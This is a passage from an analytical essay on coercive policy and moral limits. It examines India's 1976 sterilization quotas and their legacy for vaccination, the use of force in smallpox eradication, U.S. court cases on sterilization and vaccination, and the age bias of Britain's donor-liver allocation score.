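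Chief Justice Harlan Stone would have decided the case on that last point. As Prison Legal News' *Supreme Court Considers Oklahoma Punitive Sterilization Issue* explains, he wrote in his concurrence that a state could not condemn a whole class of people without letting each of them show that the law's reasons did not apply to him. Citing *Buck v. Bell*, Stone accepted that a state could sterilize someone after a proper inquiry.

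*Skinner* therefore made it much harder to write a valid sterilization law and gave later judges a basis for protecting decisions about having children. It did not overrule *Buck*, and institutions went on sterilizing patients for decades. Karst calls *Buck*'s authority as a precedent doubtful, although courts still cite it.

### India's targets

On June 25, 1975, India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a national emergency after a court found her guilty of electoral malpractice. Her government suspended many civil liberties, censored the press and jailed about 140,000 people without trial, by Amnesty International's estimate. Her younger son, Sanjay, held no government post but had great influence over officials, and he made family planning one of the five points of his own program.

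In April 1976 the health minister, Karan Singh, announced a new population policy, which he presented in *Population Policy Statement by Dr. Karan Singh* as part of "a frontal assault on the citadels of poverty". He agreed that education and economic growth lower birth rates but thought that India could not wait for them. The historian Rebecca Williams argues in *Storming the Citadels of Poverty* that the government saw family planning as a technocratic fix for poverty, and that popular memory of the sterilizations has obscured this aim. Officials who believed in the program could think that they were helping the people they pressed to be sterilized.

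Singh aimed to cut the birth rate from 35 to 25 per thousand by 1984. Officials couldn't assign a birth rate to individual employees, so they assigned numbers of sterilizations. Pelras and Renk (2022), in *When Sterilizations Lower Immunizations*, explain that the central government decided how far the birth rate should fall and used a formula to divide the necessary sterilizations among the states. Each state's top civil servant passed its target to district officials, who divided it among all departments, not only health. Teachers, police officers and tax collectors could all have quotas, often weekly.

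Money and careers depended on the results. Singh tied 8 percent of central aid for state development plans to performance in family planning. From May 1976 the government paid 150 rupees for sterilizing someone with two children or fewer, 100 for someone with three and 70 for someone with more. These payments also had to cover drugs and dressings.

*The U.P. Government Servants (Special Provisions Relating to Family Planning) Rules, 1976* applied to married employees of the Uttar Pradesh government who had at least three children, with exceptions for older couples and some others. The state would not promote such an employee until he or his wife was sterilized. If neither was sterilized within three months, he lost free treatment in government hospitals, his right to government housing and future cost-of-living increases. If he had another child, he paid triple rent for any government housing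 he still occupied and had to retire at 55. A woman with three children could take maternity leave for another birth only if she agreed to sterilization at the delivery.

Rule 11 also required every employee to "motivate" as many eligible people to be sterilized as the state directed, and allowed the state to stop the salary of anyone who failed. *Why is the Vaccination Rate Low in India?* (Sur, 2021) reports that in June 1976, before these rules took effect, more than 24,000 health workers in Uttar Pradesh went unpaid because they had missed their quotas. Officials in various places also demanded a sterilization certificate from members of the public who wanted housing, irrigation water, a ration card or care at a public clinic.

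No compulsory sterilization law took effect in India. Singh declined to propose a national one "at least for the time being" because many areas lacked enough doctors and administrators, and he invited states to pass their own. Maharashtra's legislature approved a bill to sterilize couples with three or more children, but the central government sent it back for revision. Officials still forced people to be sterilized. On November 6, 1976, police surrounded the village of Uttawar in Haryana before dawn and ordered every male over 15 to the main road. They took about 400 men into custody, many on suspicion of owning weapons or threatening violence, and the men were then taken to clinics for sterilization.

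### Eight million operations

Doctors in India sterilized 1.7 million people in September 1976, as many as in an average year over the previous decade. About three quarters of those sterilized in 1976–77 were men, because a vasectomy is quick and doctors could do it in a temporary camp.

*Data on Sterilization* (2025), an answer by India's Ministry of Home Affairs to a member of parliament, gives figures for each state from the Shah Commission, a later official inquiry. A selection of these figures shows how far some states exceeded the central government's targets for them.

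| State or territory | Operations, 1975–76 | Target, 1976–77 | Operations, 1976–77 | Operations as share of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi | 22,510 | 29,000 | 138,517 | 478% |
| Haryana | 57,942 | 52,000 | 222,000 | 427% |
| Madhya Pradesh | 112,000 | 267,500 | 1,001,000 | 374% |
| Uttar Pradesh | 128,000 | 400,000 | 837,000 | 209% |
| Tamil Nadu | 270,691 | 500,000 | 569,756 | 114% |
| Kerala | 156,622 | 222,500 | 206,600 | 93% |
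| All India | 2,624,755 | 4,255,500 | 8,132,209 | 191% |

Haryana carried out almost four times as many sterilizations in 1976–77 as in the year before, even though its target was lower than the previous year's total, so the official targets cannot explain the scale of the campaign. Several states raised their own targets to please the central leadership, much as Chinese officials had competed to report record harvests. Sur cites an earlier finding that a state capital's distance from New Delhi, a rough measure of Sanjay Gandhi's influence, accounted for two thirds of the differences among states.

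The number of sterilizations is a poor proxy for lower birth rates and a worse one for less poverty. Under a quota, an official got the same credit for sterilizing a man of 60 as for one of 25. According to Pelras and Renk, the Shah Commission received 110,701 reports of operations on people who did not qualify because they were unmarried, were over 55 or had fewer than two children.

Nobody knows how many of the eight million people objected. When the member of parliament asked the ministry whether its records separated voluntary operations from forced ones, the ministry answered with totals. Some men surely wanted a vasectomy or the payment. Pelras and Renk doubt that many did, because most of the men who accepted the operation before 1975 were poor and illiterate, and more accepted it after bad harvests and when the payments were large. A father who agrees to an operation to feed his family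 during a bad year has consented in a weak sense.

### The election and the inquiry

In January 1977 Indira Gandhi unexpectedly called an election, and the campaign stopped almost at once. Voters removed her Congress party from power in March. EBSCO's account calls the forced sterilizations decisive, and *Sterilizations and immunization in India* (Pelras and Renk, 2021) quotes an opposition slogan that urged voters to "get rid of Indira and save your penis". States with more coercion were more likely to vote out the party in power. But those states also had more complaints about arrests and other abuses, so sterilization may not explain the whole difference.

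The new government announced in a policy statement, reproduced in NPTEL's *Revision by Janata Party*, that it was "totally against any legislation for compulsory sterilization". It also appointed a retired chief justice, J. C. Shah, to investigate abuses under the Emergency. His commission received 9,566 complaints of force or compulsion in the family planning program, and reports that 548 unmarried people had been sterilized. According to the ministry, the commission also received reports of 1,774 deaths linked to the operations. Other summaries of the commission's report give 1,690 and 1,778.

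Voters ended the campaign, but no one was punished for it. According to a note to an online copy of the Shah Commission's final report, Indira Gandhi tried to recall copies of the report after she returned to office in January 1980. The Supreme Court found that the government had not lawfully set up the special courts meant to hear the cases, so no trials took place. Several officials the commission had blamed went on to successful careers.

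### Lasting effects

The campaign may not have lowered birth rates. Singh and Vincent (2026), in *Coercive Policies and the Persistence of Violence*, compared Indian districts where sterilizations rose sharply with districts where they rose less, and found no evidence of lower fertility in the first group. Their method would not detect an equal fall everywhere, but the campaign was so uneven that a large effect should have shown up. They also found that, after the Emergency, murders rose by 17 percent and reported rapes by 33 percent in the first group relative to the second. The murder result is more reliable, because women may have become more likely to report rape. Singh and Vincent suspect that humiliation and trauma changed how men behaved and what they taught their sons, though they could not observe this directly.

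Other researchers have asked whether people who experienced the campaign came to avoid public health workers. Many of the workers who pressed villagers to be sterilized later asked them to vaccinate their children. In 2002, during a polio outbreak in northern India, a rumor spread that the polio drops were secretly meant to sterilize children.

Sur compared the increase in sterilizations in each state in 1976–77 with children's vaccination records from a national survey of 2015–16. A direct comparison could mislead because officials may have pushed hardest in states where people already distrusted medicine. Sur therefore used distance from New Delhi as an instrument, a variable meant to affect vaccination only through its effect on sterilization. Sur estimated that the average increase in sterilizations lowered a state's vaccination completion rate by 8.1 percentage points. The overall rate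 in the sample was 32.1 percent.

Distance from Delhi could also affect vaccination in other ways. Pelras and Renk call the causal claim "tricky" because northern and southern India have differed in many respects over four decades. Sur found that distance did not predict the increase in sterilizations in 1975–76, before the campaign. This supports the historical account of Sanjay Gandhi's influence, but it doesn't rule out that states near Delhi had worse schools or clinics for unrelated reasons. Sur's revised paper, *Understanding Vaccine Hesitancy*, adds a comparison across geographic boundaries and reports that child mortality is 60 percent higher in places with more exposure. An eight-point drop in vaccination could hardly cause so large an increase by itself. Mothers in those states also had fewer hospital births and less care in pregnancy, which may explain some of the increase, but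 its size suggests that distance also reflects other differences.

Sur measured completed vaccinations, so a missed vaccine could reflect a distant clinic rather than parents' refusal. There is some indirect evidence of refusal. Where exposure to the campaign was higher, more mothers said they had given birth at home because of custom, family objections or distrust of clinics, while cost and distance mattered no more than elsewhere. In *Understanding the Paradox of Primary Health Care Use*, Sur also links the campaign to many households' choice to pay private practitioners, who often lack medical qualifications, instead of using free public doctors.

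Pelras and Renk have better evidence for a shorter period. They used a 1982 rural survey to compare children born after April 1976 with their older siblings, which controls for fixed differences between families or regions. In a state that carried out twice its target number of sterilizations, the younger children were about 14 percentage points less likely to have received any vaccine than in a state that only just met its target. About 84 percent of the older children had received one. Random variation alone would produce a gap this large about 1 percent of the time. Uptake of the triple vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus also appeared to fall, but this result was less certain. The comparison covers only 16 states and assumes that coercion did not change the age at which children got their first vaccine. In the published version, *When Sterilizations Lower Immunizations*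 (2023), Pelras and Renk used a district-level measure and again found a fall in vaccination.

There is therefore fairly strong evidence that the campaign reduced vaccination in the years just after it, but much weaker evidence that it still does forty years later.

### Whom courts and voters protected

Voters stopped compulsory sterilization in India but not in the United States, and the number of people affected may explain much of the difference. India's campaign sterilized about one person in 70 within a year, most of them men who could vote and whose families could vote. Over decades, American institutions sterilized roughly one person in 1,900, relative to the 1940 population. Their patients were mostly poor, had few allies and were often confined. Many voters supported the sterilization laws, which elected legislators had passed. A small, despised group cannot rely on elections for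 protection as a majority can, so it also needs a rule that binds the majority and judges who will enforce it.

The wording of such a rule also matters. A ban on operating on anyone who refuses would have covered the men of Uttawar, and also Carrie Buck if the state had let her refuse instead of having a board decide for her. It would not have covered a clerk in Uttar Pradesh who signed a consent form to keep his hospital care. To protect him, the rule would also have had to forbid officials to withhold pay, food or medical treatment from people who declined. Even then, if his supervisor's salary depended on a quota, the supervisor would have had a reason to find another way to pressure him.

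India kept its national sterilization targets until 1996, but after 1977 officials mostly targeted women, for whom the operation is more dangerous. By 2015–16, according to Outlook India's *Emergency Mass Sterilisations*, 36 percent of couples relied on female sterilization and 0.3 percent on male. Human Rights Watch's *India Target Driven Sterilization Harming Women* (2012) reported that some state authorities were still promoting sterilization with gold coins and prize drawings that included cars. In 2014 more than a dozen women died after operations at camps in the state of Chhattisgarh. According to the Population Foundation of India's *No More Sterilisation Camps*, the foundation's investigation of spending and incentives there became part of the evidence before India's Supreme Court. In 2016 the court ordered the states to close the camps.

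## Smallpox eradication and compulsory vaccination

India recorded its last case of smallpox in May 1975, a month before Indira Gandhi declared the Emergency. Karan Singh, the health minister who announced the sterilization policy in 1976, had protected the smallpox campaign from its critics, and officials in both programs sometimes used force. But the smallpox campaign achieved its goal. It is the best example for defenders of central planning for collective welfare, because it helped end a disease that had killed about two million people a year, and a strict ban on forced treatment might have hindered it.

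### The disease and the campaign

Smallpox caused fever and a blistering rash, and left many survivors scarred or blind. By a common estimate, repeated in DailyRounds' *The incredible tale of how smallpox was fought out of India*, it killed 300 to 500 million people in the twentieth century. The figure is rough because officials never heard about most cases. In 1967 researchers visited every house in Matlab, a rural area of East Pakistan (now Bangladesh), and found 119 cases from the previous year, 29 of them fatal. Officials had recorded 13 of the 119.

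In 1966 smallpox was still infecting 10 to 15 million people a year in 31 countries, according to Nepali Times' *How Nepal eradicated the smallpox virus*. The World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified eradication program in 1967. Ali Maow Maalin, an unvaccinated hospital cook in Somalia, caught the last natural case in October 1977. Independent experts certified eradication in December 1979, and the WHO ratified their finding in 1980.

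Nobody knows how many people would have died without the program, because many countries had already eliminated the disease. But even if yearly deaths had fallen to a tenth of their 1966 level, smallpox would have killed about nine million people since 1980.

### From mass vaccination to finding cases

At first, most countries with smallpox tried to vaccinate everybody. If each patient would infect R others in a population without immunity, outbreaks shrink once more than 1 − 1/R of people are immune, because each patient then infects fewer than one other person on average. With R = 5, a plausible value for smallpox, more than 80 percent must be immune.

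This calculation assumes that immune people are evenly mixed with everyone else. They were far from evenly mixed in East Pakistan, according to *Bangladesh*, a chapter of the WHO's official history, which leaders of the program helped write. Vaccinators there reported 140 million vaccinations between 1961 and 1966, more than twice the population. They had exaggerated, and had repeatedly vaccinated schoolchildren, who were easy to reach, while missing other people altogether. National coverage could therefore look high enough while smallpox still spread among infants, migrants and refugees.

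The alternative was surveillance and containment. Smallpox patients had a visible rash and had usually caught the disease through face-to-face contact one to two and a half weeks before they fell ill. Vaccination soon after exposure could still prevent it. Health workers therefore looked for patients, isolated them at home, and vaccinated their households, neighbors and other contacts. If they reached all these people in time, the virus could not spread, even if few people elsewhere were immune. The American epidemiologist William Foege had used the method in Nigeria when vaccine was scarce. Foege (2011) compares it to firefighting, in which crews aim water at the burning house rather than the houses next door. East Pakistan adopted the method and stopped transmission within eight months, in August 1970, though refugees brought smallpox back after the 1971 war.

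Containment depended on local information that the government did not have. In the week before India's first large search, in October 1973, health offices in Uttar Pradesh and Bihar reported 488 cases. *India and the Himalayan Area*, another chapter of the official history, reports that searchers then found 9,815 cases in only about 1 percent of the villages. They asked schoolchildren, tea-shop customers and people at weekly markets, where two searchers could question several hundred visitors a day. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980* reports that in Ethiopia and Somalia, local recruits who could not read did this work better than educated people from the cities.

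Indian health workers had often concealed cases, much as Chinese officials had concealed hunger, but the campaign's managers checked what they were told. Supervisors claimed that their staff had searched 90 percent of villages in the first round, but independent teams found they had covered less than half. Managers then made such checks routine, and they repeated searches that had missed too many places. They also offered rewards for reporting cases. When health workers kept quiet about the money to claim it themselves, managers began paying both the worker and the informant. In June 1974, a month after India's epidemic peaked, the program's director, Donald Henderson, told staff that high case counts could be encouraging, because staff could control only the outbreaks they had found. Bangladesh's health secretary instead made senior staff promise to resign if cases appeared after a certain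 date, and reports of cases dried up.

Many senior officials still preferred mass vaccination. Bihar's health minister was ready to order it in June 1974, until a doctor from one of the districts said that when a house caught fire in his village, people put water on that house, not on every house. The minister gave containment one more month.

The new method needed far less compulsion because most people's refusal no longer mattered. By 1975, teams vaccinated everyone within a mile of an outbreak, which in the countryside meant 4,000 to 5,000 people. India had roughly 220 new outbreaks in the first half of that year. If all of them had been rural, the teams would have needed the cooperation of about a million people, out of a population of some 600 million. But those people came under more pressure than they would have in a mass campaign, since one missed contact could start another outbreak.

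### Force in the last stages

Much of the coercion was confinement. The campaign hired four guards for each infected house to keep the patient inside, vaccinate visitors and bring food, and workers nailed the spare doors shut. During a 1974 epidemic in the steel city of Jamshedpur, they barricaded the bridges and main roads and let nobody pass without a vaccination. At Pawapuri, a Jain holy site, military police quarantined the whole village. Organizers there also won over the Jains' religious leader, and The India Forum (2020) describes more than 1,000 pilgrims volunteering to vaccinate, cook and keep watch.

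Greenough (1995), in *Intimidation, coercion and resistance in the final stages*, reviewed episodes from 1973 to 1975 in which American doctors working for the WHO in South Asia intimidated local health officials and used coercive methods. In one case, health officials and police drove to a tribal family's house in Bihar at midnight, broke down the door, held the family down and vaccinated them.

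The official history includes a similar case. In May 1975 a supervisor in Bihar reported that his team had climbed over a family's compound walls and "forcibly inoculated each family member". The team missed a four-month-old boy, who had left with his mother before containment began. When the two returned, the father hid them and lied to the doctors who came looking. The boy fell ill on April 30.

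Nobody has counted the forced vaccinations. *The World Health Organization and global smallpox eradication* (Bhattacharya, 2008) calls force the exception, but cites unpublished letters showing that campaign staff planned it carefully with politicians, police and soldiers, and that almost everyone involved later played this down. Greenough also thinks official reports understated coercion. Forced vaccinations were therefore probably a small share of the total, but they went beyond a few doctors losing their tempers. *Considering the "public" in public health* (Juran, Trivedi and Kolivras, 2017) argues that the campaign stripped people of human rights, and that many had refused for deeply held religious or cultural reasons.

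The people who used force believed that the goal justified it. One American worker recalled breaking down doors and vaccinating crying women because the rule was that everybody got vaccinated. "I was awful in my conviction of purity of purpose," the worker said. From January 1975, official instructions required Indian teams to treat every outbreak as an absolute emergency and vaccinate nearly the whole village within two or three days, which left little time to persuade anyone.

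### Whether force was necessary

Defenders of force can point out that containment often failed because people escaped it. Before mid-1974, some Indians who feared or objected to vaccination hid themselves and their children when teams arrived, and smallpox kept spreading. The historian Randall Packard thinks the campaign succeeded only "by the thinnest of margins".

Speed also saved lives. India reported 893 cases in December 1974. If about a quarter of patients died, as in Matlab, each extra month at that level would have killed about 220 people. Another epidemic as large as the one in 1974, when India reported 188,003 cases, would have killed about 45,000.

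However, by September 1973 simpler containment and mass vaccination had already stopped smallpox in all but five countries. When Indian and WHO staff studied their failures at the end of 1974, they blamed slow vaccination, unvaccinated visitors and careless follow-up searches. They responded with larger teams, some of which camped in the villages to reach people who were away during the day. In 1974, 25 to 30 percent of India's outbreaks were still producing new cases more than 20 days after containment began. In 1975, only 5 percent were. Force may have contributed, but most of the improvement is more likely due to the additional staff.

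The campaign also made cooperation easier. Beggars with smallpox refused isolation because they had to beg to eat. An American epidemiologist, Stephen Jones, rented a house for one such family and bought them rice, although administrators had rejected the idea. The campaign later supported hundreds of beggar families the same way. Jones told KFF Health News' *Zero Pox* that his time in Bihar had taught him about "being overzealous and not treating people with respect".

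Posting guards was a cheap alternative to breaking into a house. Guards earned five rupees a day, so four guards for 42 days cost 840 rupees, or about $93. For that price, plus food, the campaign could have watched a family that refused vaccination until the family posed no danger.

Force could also make patients harder to find. The father who hid his baby had resisted from the start, but a family that had seen vaccinators climb over its walls had even more reason to hide the next patient. California Healthline's *Bodies Remember* recounts that many Indians already distrusted health workers because of earlier pressure to accept sterilization. Greenough concludes that coercion contained outbreaks in the short run but may have turned people against later vaccination campaigns.

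Force seems to have been quicker in individual houses but seldom necessary. This is hard to prove, because nobody compared similar districts that did and did not use it.

### A five-dollar fine

The U.S. Supreme Court had considered compulsory smallpox vaccination seventy years earlier. During an outbreak in 1902, the board of health in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered residents to get vaccinated if they had not been in the previous five years. Under state law, an adult who refused had to pay $5, less than $200 in today's money. Henning Jacobson, a Lutheran pastor, refused because he and his son had reacted badly to earlier vaccinations.

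In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the Court upheld the penalty 7–2. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that a community may protect itself against an epidemic, but that officials must not go far beyond what public safety reasonably requires. He also suggested that courts could protect someone whose health made vaccination dangerous. Massachusetts's highest court had already said that if someone refuses vaccination by officials, "it is not in their power to vaccinate him by force". Holmes did not mention that limit when he cited *Jacobson* in Carrie Buck's case.

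A fine leaves the choice to the person who would be vaccinated. Someone with a strong reason to refuse can pay, and the state can return the money if it was wrong, but it cannot undo an injection. The difference between a penalty and forced vaccination shrinks as the penalty grows. In 1972, officials in a Bangladeshi refugee camp gave relief supplies only to people who accepted vaccination, which left hungry refugees little choice.

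Fines suit a vaccination campaign that can tolerate some refusals as long as most people are immune. *Coercion and Its Discontents* argues that mandates raise vaccination rates faster than persuasion does, and that a government may prevent people from harming one another. But a fine is less useful when someone has just spent a week nursing a smallpox patient, because he can pay it and then infect people in a crowded market. Officials have to keep him away from others until they know he is not infected.

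### Using a person and stopping a threat

Confining a smallpox patient differs from most of the sacrifices that side constraints forbid. A surgeon who kills a man for his organs uses him, because the five people who receive them would have died if he had never come to the hospital. A smallpox patient's neighbors would be safe if he were not there, and confining him only removes the danger he brings. The philosopher Warren Quinn drew a similar distinction in 1989 and argued that harming people to benefit from their presence is harder to justify than harming them to remove an obstacle or danger they create.

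The patient has done nothing wrong, so he is what Nozick called an innocent threat. In Nozick's example, someone throws a man down a well while you are at the bottom, and you can save yourself only by destroying him with a ray gun. Nozick thought a ban on violence against innocent people might not apply here, but he declined to settle the question. Vaccination is much easier to defend than firing the ray gun because it usually benefits the person vaccinated too, although the smallpox vaccine killed roughly one in a million people who received it for the first time.

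### Three rules applied to the campaign

An absolute ban on bodily interference would have prevented the midnight raids. If it covered only injections, it would probably have led to few extra deaths, because the campaign could have posted guards at the homes of families who refused. More people would have died where a whole village refused.

If the ban also covered physical confinement, it would have removed the guards and roadblocks that containment relied on. Before officials controlled the Jamshedpur epidemic, travelers from the city started 300 outbreaks with at least 2,000 cases, or about 500 deaths at Matlab's death rate. Without the power to confine people, the campaign might have taken years longer or failed in South Asia.

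Such a ban also has to specify who may refuse vaccination on a child's behalf. In Matlab, smallpox killed 17 of the 34 patients under five. A rule meant to protect each individual could require vaccinating a baby against his father's wishes.

If a ban on forced vaccination had an exception for when enough lives were at stake, its effect would depend on how officials counted those lives. Any vaccinator could claim to have passed the threshold by counting everyone whom eradication would save. The count would be much smaller if it included only the lives saved by forcing one family. Four fifths of India's outbreaks in 1975 had four cases or fewer, so preventing one of these would have saved about one life at most.

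That smaller figure is too low for the final outbreaks, because a single surviving chain of infection could have undone the whole campaign. But guards could also have broken the chain, and the threshold should count only the lives that gentler methods would not save. By that count, force would rarely have been justified. Still, an official with two days to vaccinate a village would be tempted to count everyone in the world instead.

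A rule that allowed force only against a person who endangers others would have kept most of the campaign's benefits. Officials could have isolated patients, quarantined their contacts and, if nothing milder worked, forcibly vaccinated people who had been exposed, but not everyone within a mile or in a whole state. Even in Bihar in May 1974, the worst month, only about one person in 1,700 was a reported case, so a resident with no known exposure posed little danger. The rule would have allowed the midnight raid only if that family had been near a patient and guards could not have contained the risk.

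The problem with this rule is that officials may call anyone dangerous, just as Virginia's legislators described the people they wanted to sterilize as a menace. With smallpox, such claims were unusually easy to check. Campaign staff already recorded the names of patients, household members and visitors in a book for each outbreak, so a supervisor could ask whether a person had met a patient in the previous 17 days. If not, the vaccinators would have had to persuade that person or leave.

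## Britain's algorithm for allocating donor livers

A health service with one donor liver and hundreds of waiting patients has to choose who receives it. Since March 2018, the United Kingdom has made many of these decisions with the Transplant Benefit Score, a formula that predicts how much longer each patient would live with the liver on offer than without it. According to *National Liver Offering Scheme*, an introduction by NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, the formula should gain more years of life from donated livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list. The formula is used daily to pursue an aggregate objective, but its role is modest because it can only rank patients for a liver.

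### How the score works

Before 2018, the National Health Service (NHS) offered livers to transplant centers by region, and doctors at each center usually chose the patient in greatest need. A guide from the British Liver Trust describes three goals that the NHS considered for a national scheme. Ranking by need puts the sickest patients first. Ranking by utility, meaning expected survival after a transplant, favors patients who are less ill. Ranking by benefit uses the difference between expected survival with a transplant and without one.

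Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, explain how the scheme's developers chose among these goals. The developers built one statistical model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant. They simulated which patients in a separate group would have received livers under each model alone and under the two combined. They preferred the combination, based on deaths on the list and years of life.

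Let S₁(t) be the predicted chance that a patient is alive t years after receiving a particular liver, and S₀(t) the chance that she is alive after t years without a transplant. The score is

TBS = ∫₀⁵ S₁(t) dt − ∫₀⁵ S₀(t) dt

Each integral gives the number of days she can expect to live within the next five years, so nobody can score more than 1,826. The original models used 28 variables, 21 about the patient and seven about the donor (Drezga‐Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues, *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, 2025). The current policy, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), lists 22, including the patient's age, disease and blood test results, and the donor's age and cause of death.

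When a liver becomes available, a computer calculates a new score for every suitable patient, and the NHS offers the liver to whoever scores highest. That patient's surgeon can decline it but cannot give it to another patient.

The score doesn't govern every transplant. Patients whose livers have suddenly failed come first, along with some children and people who need several organs. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped go to regional centers, where doctors choose the recipient. The computer sets aside a random tenth of the livers that reach the main adult list for people with "variant syndromes", conditions such as unbearable itching that can justify a transplant even when the patient is not close to death. These patients receive offers in order of waiting time. NHS Blood and Transplant's October 2025 *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* counts 2,389 livers transplanted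 through offers ranked by the score, a little over a third of the 6,623 transplants in the period it covers.

### Why a five-year limit favors older patients

The formula measures benefit over only five years, so it tends to favor a 65-year-old over a 30-year-old, even though the younger patient would usually gain more years from a new liver.

In NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on Liver Transplantation 2024/2025*, 95 percent of adults who had a planned first transplant were alive after one year and 83 percent after five. If deaths were spread evenly between those points, the average recipient would live for about 4.5 of the five years after the transplant. The first integral is close to 4.5 for nearly everyone, so differences in the score come mainly from the second, which measures how soon a patient would die without a transplant.

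Researchers showed the effect in 2024 by applying the score to records of more than 1,800 patients from Edinburgh's transplant unit, supplemented with synthetic data. The older and younger patients were equally ill by the standard measures of liver disease.

| Median, in days | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 263 | 861 |
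| Difference between these medians | 1,336 | 712 |
| Published median score | 1,317 | 706 |

The last two rows differ slightly because the median of a set of differences doesn't always equal the difference between two medians, but the approximation is close enough to show where the age gap comes from. Survival with a transplant accounts for only 26 of the 624 days that separate the two groups in the third row.

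Suppose that a woman of 30 would live 35 more years with a new liver and a man of 65 would live 12. Without one, she would live 2.4 years and he would live 0.7, both close to the median for their age group. The liver would therefore add 32.6 years to her life and 11.3 to his. Over the first five years alone, she would gain 2.6 years and he would gain 4.3, so he gets it.

Giving him the liver could still be the right choice. Unlike him, she has time to wait for another, and if she gets one within two years, they both live. But the score compares a transplant now with no transplant, and it doesn't count the time she has already waited. When the next liver arrives, it may go to a patient who joined the list that week. Her score rises as she gets sicker, but by then the operation is more dangerous.

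In the Edinburgh study, some older patients could score high enough to expect an offer even when their disease was too mild to meet the usual minimum for joining the list, while many younger patients had to be severely ill to score that high. The systems in the United States and in the Eurotransplant countries of continental Europe did not favor patients by age. The researchers also doubted the algorithm's predictions, partly because of biases in the waiting-list data. Doctors have usually given transplants to the sickest patients, so nobody can observe how long those patients would have lived without one.

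### Sarah Meredith and the warning of 2015

Sarah Meredith, who has cystic fibrosis, joined the liver transplant waiting list in July 2021 and moved from Devon to Cambridge to be near the hospital. Two years later, aged 31 and in pain every day, she had not received a call. She told BBC News, in *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*, that her greatest worry was "having my family watch me slowly die". Before the algorithm, patients aged 26 to 39 waited on average about 40 days longer than patients over 60. By 2023 they were waiting 156 days longer. The headline is wrong because the gap had grown fourfold, not the wait itself.

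*Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, by Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, draws on a Financial Times investigation of Meredith's case. She learned by accident that the score existed. Her own liver doctors knew little about it, and when she asked the NHS to explain it, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She later found an online calculator, built by the surgeon and data scientist Ewen Harrison and his team, which showed how much her age counted against her. She could not appeal, and her doctors could not override the ranking.

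The liver specialist Palak Trivedi told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. The Edinburgh results suggest that he exaggerated, because some very sick younger patients could reach the necessary score. Younger patients can also receive livers that regional centers allocate. But a patient who must become dangerously ill before she can compete still has good reason to complain.

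A patient group had predicted the problem during the official consultation in 2015, warning that "capping survival at five years in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients". It also pointed out that long waits can deprive young people of careers and families. The developers had chosen five years because their data did not cover a longer period. The measure left out most of what a young patient stood to gain from the beginning, so it was flawed even without the gaming seen in the usual examples of Goodhart's law.

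Narayanan and colleagues think the developers may not have realized how strongly the cap affected younger patients. Public explanations of the scheme listed the formula's variables, which encouraged people to look for unfairness in them. But removing age from the formula would not have made it count the later decades of a 30-year-old's life.

### Patients with cancer

The score was wrong in a different way about patients with liver cancer. The developers had used separate models for patients with and without cancer because the data came from different sources. As a result, if two patients were otherwise alike, the score predicted that the one with cancer would live longer on the waiting list (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*). Longer predicted survival without a transplant lowers a patient's score, and for the first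 three years cancer patients rarely received a liver through the scoring system.

A specialist could read the equations, but each looked reasonable on its own. The error showed up only when researchers entered the same imaginary patient twice, once with cancer and once without. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the models in October 2022, and in May 2023 it also removed hospitalization from the score for patients without cancer. In April 2025 seven patient charities were still asking, in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), whether the change had helped cancer patients as intended.

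Clinicians Raj and colleagues defended the scheme in a reply in the Lancet. According to a reader's comment on Narayanan and colleagues' essay, they argued that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers and do badly after early transplants because the cancer comes back. This could justify making many cancer patients wait, but it doesn't explain why adding cancer to an otherwise identical patient should lengthen predicted survival without a transplant, since the comparison already holds the condition of the liver fixed.

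### The case for the score

The score's defenders have evidence that it saved lives. Allen and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years, while survival after a transplant did not worsen. Survival from the day a patient joined the list also improved.

After 2018, a larger share of livers went to older recipients, and death rates on the waiting list became roughly equal across age groups. An older patient, or anyone who thinks every patient should have the same chance of surviving the wait, could see this as correcting an earlier unfairness. Olive McGowan, the chief nurse at NHS Blood and Transplant, told BBC News that the service had to "prevent patients from dying on the liver transplant waiting list". This is a good argument for ranking patients by need, but a weaker one for a score that officials had introduced as a measure of benefit.

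It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the formula, because the scheme also replaced regional sharing with national sharing, which would have helped very sick patients in places with few donors under almost any ranking. Since predicted survival after a transplant hardly varies, Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the score works mainly by measuring need better than the old formula did. The full score performed better than need alone in Allen and colleagues' simulations, but comparing death rates before and after 2018 cannot separate these causes.

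Later results are also less impressive. In the three years before the scheme, 10 to 11 percent of newly listed adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year. According to NHS Blood and Transplant, the figure has since ranged from 6 to 12 percent, depending on the year patients joined the list. Survival one year after a transplant has not changed significantly. These results make it hard to treat the gains of the first two years as permanent, but they don't prove that the score stopped working, because the pandemic disrupted the scheme in 2020 and 2021 and the supply of livers varies.

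The public may not object to prediction itself. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues surveyed 172 British adults and found that 92 percent of those asked about a medical prediction thought it acceptable to give a patient lower priority because of it. The sample was small, and the question did not cover whether a prediction should stop at five years.

### Losing a liver and being harmed

Sarah Meredith's disease threatened her life, and the NHS gave livers to other people who were also seriously ill. Nobody attacked her or used her body to help someone else. A side constraint against killing people, or against operating on those who refuse, would not have changed any allocation. A broader rule against letting anyone die for lack of a liver would forbid every choice the NHS could make, because there are not enough livers.

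Liver allocation differs from taking grain out of a Chinese village or sterilizing Carrie Buck. Officials could have avoided those harms by leaving people alone, just as the surgeon who kills one patient to supply organs to five could leave that patient alone. If the NHS left every donated liver unused, more patients would die and nobody would be better off.

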